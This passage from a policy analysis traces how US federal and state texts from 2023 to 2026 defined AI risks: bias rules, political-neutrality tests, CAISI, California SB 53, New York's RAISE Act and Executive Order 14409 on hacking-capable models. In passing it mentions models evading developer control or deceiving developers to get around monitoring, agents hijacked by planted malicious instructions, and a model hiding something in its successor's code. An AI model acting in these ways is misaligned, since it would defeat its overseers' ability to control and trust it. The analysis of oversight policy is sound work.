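| Tell people about decisions against them | Yes, for rights-impacting uses | No separate requirement |
| Offer human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Offer a way to opt out | Yes, where practicable | Only in pilot programmes, when possible |
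| Deadline to comply or stop | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said agencies had fallen behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House (2025)). The new rules allow small pilot programmes to go ahead without meeting all the minimum practices.

Friedler and Selbst wrote that the two biggest changes were the lower priority given to bias and equity and a more explicit focus on managing risk. They were more struck by how much stayed the same, including the requirement to stop using AI that doesn't comply. Friedler had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and contributed to the 2024 rules, so she had some reason to stress their lasting influence, but the two texts support her view.

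The missing comparison between groups is still a serious loss. Agencies have to plan for "anticipated negative impacts, such as unlawful discrimination", and monitor for possible violations of civil rights law. But officials in the fraud detector example who looked only at the overall 4% would have no reason to anticipate a problem. Friedler and Selbst also note that OMB removed election systems and many uses in education from the list of presumed high-impact uses, though an agency could still decide that such a use met the general definition of high-impact.

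### From discrimination to political neutrality

The administration also changed what it meant by bias. In March 2025, WIRED reported that NIST had sent new terms to researchers working with the US AI Safety Institute. NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it wanted from these researchers, and it gave priority to "reducing ideological bias".

In July, America's AI Action Plan, the administration's main statement of AI policy, told NIST to remove references to "misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change" from its risk management framework. The instruction doesn't mention discrimination in general, so NIST could comply and still keep fairness among the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. It also doesn't mention AI 600-1, which covers misinformation under one of its twelve risks.

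Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, on 23 July 2025, the day the plan came out. One of his examples was an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. A year earlier, NIST had criticised image generators for the opposite fault, showing too little diversity. A developer that tries to fix this with a crude instruction to show more diverse doctors may also change the race or sex of historical figures.

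The order requires language models that the government buys to follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

These principles can conflict. When the evidence strongly supports one party's position on a factual question, an accurate answer may look partisan. The word "intentionally" is also hard to apply, since a test can measure a slant but can't show whether the developer intended it.

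In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) explained how agencies should apply those principles. When seeking bids for a language model, an agency must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, help for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If the agency thinks it needs more, it can ask about the model's training, hidden instructions, content filters, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as pairs of prompts on political topics.

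Political bias results are among the extra items that an agency may request from an AI vendor, so a vendor could meet the minimum requirement with a card that contains no political tests. The Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* overstates the requirement by reporting that vendors would have to measure and disclose political bias.

Merve Hickok argued in Lawfare in March 2026 that OMB's policy relies on vendors to evaluate themselves and does too little about existing contracts. The text supports both complaints. OMB did not require an independent test, and agencies need to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". But an agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation, which gives vendors a stronger reason to cooperate than the July commitments did. The policy lapses in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

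This partly reverses the 2023 division. The strictest rules on bias under Biden applied to particular uses, whatever model an agency chose, while Trump's order also treats bias as a property of the model, and developers may have to explain how they trained it. The request for a card also gives some force to the idea in commitment 6 that developers should report on their models, although OMB did not require those reports to cover weapons.

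Discrimination and political slant need different tests because a model can show either one without the other. For example, a model could write equally good arguments for and against gun control, yet rank the same CV lower when the applicant has a Black-sounding name. Passing a test for political neutrality is therefore little evidence that a model avoids the harms that OMB's 2024 rules addressed.

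### How developers test for the two kinds of bias

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, which Anthropic used for Claude 3, is a common test of social stereotypes. A typical question describes a grandfather and his grandson trying to book a taxi on a phone, then asks which of them was uncomfortable with the technology. In one version, the story doesn't reveal the answer, so the model should say that it can't tell. A second version adds the answer, which sometimes contradicts the stereotype, and the model should give it. Using both versions shows whether a model avoids stereotypes only by never choosing an answer. But the benchmark consists of short multiple-choice questions, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model would treat real job applicants.

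In November 2025, Anthropic published a test for political bias that closely resembles the paired prompts OMB suggested a month later. It used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one user might ask for an essay on why the Democratic approach to health care is better, and another might ask for the same essay about the Republican approach. A grader then judged whether the model had helped both users with equal depth and quality.

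| Model | Even-handed responses |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The differences between the top four models are too small to matter much. The results also call for caution because Anthropic designed the test, ran it on its own products and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main grader, though two competitors' models scored slightly higher than its own. The test measures equal treatment rather than accuracy, so a model that wrote two equally misleading essays could score well and still fail the order's truth-seeking requirement.

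In October 2025, OpenAI tested for political bias using about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranged from neutral to strongly partisan. It looked for signs such as the model presenting political opinions as its own. From a sample of real conversations, it estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. But most people ask ChatGPT about things like recipes and computer code, so the share of biased answers to political questions could be much higher.

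## After revocation: which risks stayed in federal orders and state laws

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this order rescinded many of Biden's orders and actions. Companies no longer had to report on their largest models, federal reporting no longer relied on the "dual-use foundation model" category, and agencies could drop unfinished tasks.

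Revoking the order left much of the surrounding structure in place. The Defense Production Act was still law, so Trump could have used it to send companies the same questions. NIST's testing guidance had always been voluntary and remained available. The US AI Safety Institute kept its staff and its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic because the Commerce Department, not the order, had created it.

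Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum assigned agencies to test for specific dangers. It was separate from Executive Order 14110 and stayed in force until June 2026, when Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum-11, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. The Congressional Research Service's summary of the new memorandum mentions joint testing with industry to secure data centres and AI technology, but no assignment of nuclear or biological tests like the one Biden made.

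### The safety institute becomes CAISI

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The center would still sign voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests, but would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

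Biden's 2024 memorandum had given the institute those three subjects and a fourth, "system autonomy", which Lutnick dropped. His list also omitted radiological and nuclear weapons, which had never been the institute's job. Because the list only gave examples, the center could still test whether a model evades oversight, but its director would have to argue that the risk was demonstrable.

Lutnick added foreign AI to the center's work, asking it to look for back doors and other "covert, malicious behavior" in adversaries' systems. That September the center reported that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those running on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This test measured whether outsiders could hijack an agent, whereas the 2023 order was concerned with agents that deceive their own operators.

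The center has since gained access to more models by signing testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). xAI had never joined the White House commitments.

### Security testing in the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) restored some of what Lutnick had left out. It warns that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. CAISI was to lead the tests with developers and other agencies. The warning covers more than "demonstrable" risks, so the plan gave the center room to test for dangers that nobody had yet shown to exist. The center was also to study Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

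The plan also included one of Biden's biosecurity measures. Biden had required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders, and in May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace those rules. Two months later, the plan again called for screening, backed by enforcement, and for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers.

The plan does not list loss of control among the risks to test for, but treats it elsewhere as a research problem. It acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produces a particular output, and it proposes a programme on interpretability, control and resistance to attack, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. The stated concern is that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence. Such research could help with a model that hides what it is doing, but it gives no agency a reason to check whether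 the next commercial model does so. The plan's measures are also only recommendations, so they bind no one.

### Catastrophic risk in California and New York

State legislators kept more of the 2023 definition than federal officials did. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. A "catastrophic risk" under the law is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of three things:

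- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

California's law includes all three dangers from section 3(k), with changes. The 2023 order's test was whether a model lowered the barrier for "non-experts", while California's depends on how good the model's help is, so a model that guides a trained virologist can count. The law also excludes information that was already publicly available in similar form from another source, which is a simple version of the marginal-risk test.

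The item on hacking covers only attacks carried out without meaningful human oversight. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, people chose the targets and approved the key decisions. A company could argue that this was meaningful oversight and that such an attack falls outside the definition, even if it did a billion dollars of damage.

California's law went further than Biden's order on human control because it also covers models that evade control without deception. Separately, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days. One kind of incident, which has no minimum number of casualties, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

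The California law's weak point is its threshold of 10^26 operations, the same as in the 2023 order. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, so the law's definition may exclude models that legislators would have wanted to cover.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, through CBRN weapons or through crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. It did not treat evading control as a separate route to critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law, including that law's lower casualty figure and its item on evading control. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident,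 compared with 15 days in California.

Both laws could still lose force. In December 2025, Trump signed an order on pre-empting state AI laws, according to the law firm Lathrop GPM (2026). A president can't repeal a state law by order, but his administration can challenge it in court. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, reports that the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. It also reports that a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily pre-empt certain state AI laws.

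### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company said the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about, in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that after the announcement Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called finance executives to an urgent meeting. It also reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested a licensing system like the one for new medicines.

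The White House planned to sign an order on 21 May with technology executives present, but withdrew it at the last minute. The draft asked developers to give the government 90 days of early access. In *Assessing Trump’s Executive Order on AI Oversight* (Ferren and Nguyen), Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations attributes the delay to fears that such a long review would hurt American companies competing with China. On 2 June, Trump signed a version that asked for 30 days.

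### How Executive Order 14409 works

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has two main parts. Section 2, on defence, requires agencies to strengthen their own systems and help groups such as rural hospitals and community banks get AI security tools. The Treasury Department must set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

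Section 3 creates the "covered frontier model". It gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to build a classified test of hacking ability and to design a voluntary procedure. The procedure has these steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development is covered.
2. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, decides. The director consults the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA.
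3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", who get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure.
5. The developer releases the model more widely.

The 30 days come before step 4. The order counts them back from the model's release to the partners, although *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, an Atlantic Council collection of expert comments by deBlanc-Knowles, Bansal and colleagues (2026), describes them as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have exclusive access to the model, and no deadline for the NSA's decision in step 2. Public release could therefore be delayed by much more than a month even if everyone followed the order.

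The order's purpose explains this sequence. Ferren describes it as an attempt to give defenders a head start on fixing flaws before attackers can use similar models. The 2026 order is largely an attempt to act on the July 2023 caveat about defensive uses of hacking skills, which the 2023 order's definition had left out. Ferren expects defenders to struggle to fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. He writes that finding flaws is often the easy part, but that organizations such as water treatment plants and school districts have trouble installing patches consistently. Raul Brens Jr., in the collection by deBlanc-Knowles and colleagues, questions whether 30 days is long enough, since Washington took about two months to coordinate its response to Mythos.

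### The two orders compared

| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training computation above 10^26 operations, as a stand-in for a definition based on dangerous abilities | Result of a classified test of hacking ability |
| Earliest warning to government | Before training | When a developer chooses to come forward |
| Dangers | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and others like them | Hacking |
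| What the government gets | Written reports, including test results | Access to the model |
| What is public | The definition and thresholds, but not companies' answers | Neither the test nor the threshold |
| Legal force | Compulsory reports under the Defense Production Act | Voluntary |
| Power to stop a release | None | None in the order |

The new trigger is much more closely tied to the danger. It would cover an efficient model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that hacks badly, which answers the main complaint about counting operations. Direct access also provides better evidence than a company's own account of its tests. But the government has given up advance notice of training runs, so it has no time to prepare before a dangerous model exists.

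A test score also depends on what testers connect to the model. Vinh Nguyen, writing with Ferren, points out that a model can look unremarkable by itself but become a strong hacking tool inside an automated system with access to real networks, so he wants officials to assess the whole system. If they define the system too narrowly, they will miss dangerous abilities, but if they define it too broadly, the few people qualified to run the tests won't have time for the models that matter.

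### How voluntary it is

In section 3(c), Trump ruled out reading the section as authority for a mandatory licence. The clause denies agencies a new power but leaves their existing powers in place, and section 5 expressly preserves them. Matt Petit, one of the Atlantic Council's contributors, overstates the clause when he describes it as a ban on licensing and on audits of a model's code, which it doesn't mention.

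The difference mattered within ten days, when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models on 12 June, which removed Fable from public access. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview, at the government's request, and waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Adam Conner recounts both events in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) and argues that, although no single step created a licensing system, together they amount to one without a law from Congress.

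His think tank is a longstanding opponent of Trump, and he accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate. Two cases in one month don't prove that a permanent system exists. But he is right on his central point, that a company that has just seen a competitor's product shut down will find it hard to refuse a request, whatever the order calls it. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* adds that the government acted under criteria the public had never seen.

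CSIS had predicted that Trump's order might change little, since the biggest developers already let CAISI test their models. That was a fair reading of the text, which compels nothing, whereas Biden could compel a report. But the Trump administration later used a different statute to take a model off the market, which Biden never tried to do.

### Why the order covers only hacking

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, welcomed the order but wanted more from it. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order* (Rosen and O'Brien), Theo Bearman argues that the NSA should also count abilities in CBRN weapons and in "autonomous R&D acceleration", meaning AI that speeds up AI research on its own, because otherwise officials would notice those dangers only after they appeared. Automated research was on neither 2023 list, although Biden's 2024 memorandum had called for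 tests of whether models could automate the creation of dangerous models.

Joe O'Brien identifies a related gap in the access window, which counts back from a release and so never covers a model that stays inside the company. Companies use their best models internally first, often long before a release and sometimes without ever releasing them. The gap would matter most for loss of control, because a model that helps write its successor's code has more opportunity to hide something than a chatbot does. O'Brien says the government should already be hiring specialists in near-future risks, including loss of control and biosecurity.

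The administration has explained why it acted on hacking. Trump wrote in the order that advanced AI brings "new national security considerations" and that heavy regulation would stifle the industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the aims as stronger cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and continued American leadership. A spokeswoman, Liz Huston, quoted by IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI who had resisted regulation, said that the shorter window would let companies take part without delaying releases, and that officials meant to cover only large jumps in hacking ability like Mythos's. None of these statements explains why the order leaves out biology or loss of control.

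There are two reasonable explanations for the administration's focus on hacking. First, the risk is more immediate, which is why Nitansha Bansal of the Atlantic Council thinks the focus was right. The evidence supports her, because a model had already helped break into real organisations, while nobody had shown that a novice could make a biological weapon with a chatbot. Second, CAISI still covers biological and chemical risks. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expects the center to have a meaningful role in future reviews because so much of the government's expertise is there.

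That second explanation leaves two gaps. CAISI's mandate doesn't name radiological or nuclear weapons, and no federal text now directs anyone to test whether commercial models can evade human control. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former White House science adviser, warns that taking hacking away from CAISI could confuse companies about which agency to work with. Samuel Hammond, who had criticised the 2023 compute threshold, would have preferred to keep the main testing at CAISI, because testing by a spy agency could reduce trust in the models abroad.

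### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary procedure on time. An official confirmed this on 3 August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The next day, the White House explained the procedure to staff from selected companies. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement and that the public would not see it.

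Outsiders know about the framework only through leaks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". National security risks could include biological weapons, so the framework might cover more risks than the order. But in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), people who described the framework to the reporters presented it as a way to vet cybersecurity risks.

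During the review, companies would restrict their employees' access to the model, keep it in a high-security environment and log who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part. They also encouraged companies to submit versions close to the planned release, an improvement on the unfinished versions of GPT-4 and o1 that outside testers had received.

The framework exempts open models and includes a statement that nothing in it restricts them after release. This reverses the 2023 approach, when the definition covered models that someone could easily modify. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the best American ones, and the exemption makes sense if they stay well behind. If the gap is only a few months, though, the framework protects defenders for only that long. According to Mitchell (2026) in *SCOOP*, officials told companies that they were considering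 extending the framework to open models.

Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that nobody outside the process knows who the trusted partners will be, or whether they can include allied governments. In September, more than 25 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the text. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that they argued secrecy favours the biggest companies, because officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. The secrecy probably does little immediate harm to a small company whose models are nowhere near the threshold, but a company approaching it can't plan for a rule it hasn't read.

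Secrecy is easier to defend for the test questions than for the threshold or the rules about partners, because developers could train on leaked questions and the scores would then mean little. Hammond pointed out that companies already publish results on hacking and biology without revealing the questions. Dean Ball, who had worked on the Action Plan at the White House, objected that most laboratory staff have no security clearance, so researchers may not know whether the model they are training is covered.

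Another objection, from Mingyan Liu in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, and nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money, so they could provide a second opinion while keeping the questions secret. But their checks would take up part of a 30-day window that Bearman already considers short.

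CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reported the same on 13 October. Some in Congress want to replace the framework with a law. Even Senator Ted Cruz, who had attacked the 2023 order, said after Trump signed the new order that it was Congress's turn to address catastrophic risk.

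### Every list since July 2023

The table follows the dangers from text to text. "Control" includes self-replication, autonomy and evasion of oversight, which the texts treat differently.

| Text | Biological and chemical weapons | Radiological and nuclear weapons | Hacking | Control | Bias | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Both | Radiological | Yes | Self-replication | Yes | Voluntary, never withdrawn |
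| Order 14110, definition, October 2023 | Both | Both | Yes | Evasion through deception | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| Order 14110, interim reporting list | Biological | No | Yes | Self-replication | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| Order 14110, Energy Department tools | Both | Nuclear | Not by name | No | No | Revoked January 2025 |
| NIST AI 600-1, July 2024 | Both | Both | Yes | No | Yes | Voluntary |
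| National security memorandum, October 2024 | Both | Both | Yes | Autonomy | Where appropriate | Replaced June 2026 |
| NIST AI 800-1, second draft, January 2025 | Both | Named, without methods | Yes | Only in a quoted definition | No | Voluntary draft |
| CAISI mandate, June 2025 | Both | No | Yes | No | No | Current |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Both | Both | Yes | Research only | Political bias | Recommendations |
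| California SB 53, September 2025 | Both | Both | Yes, without human oversight | Evasion of control, and deception of the developer | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Both | Both | Yes, without human oversight | Evasion of control | No | Takes effect January 2027 |
| Order 14409, June 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | No | Voluntary |
| Framework under Order 14409, August 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Voluntary, unpublished in October 2026 |
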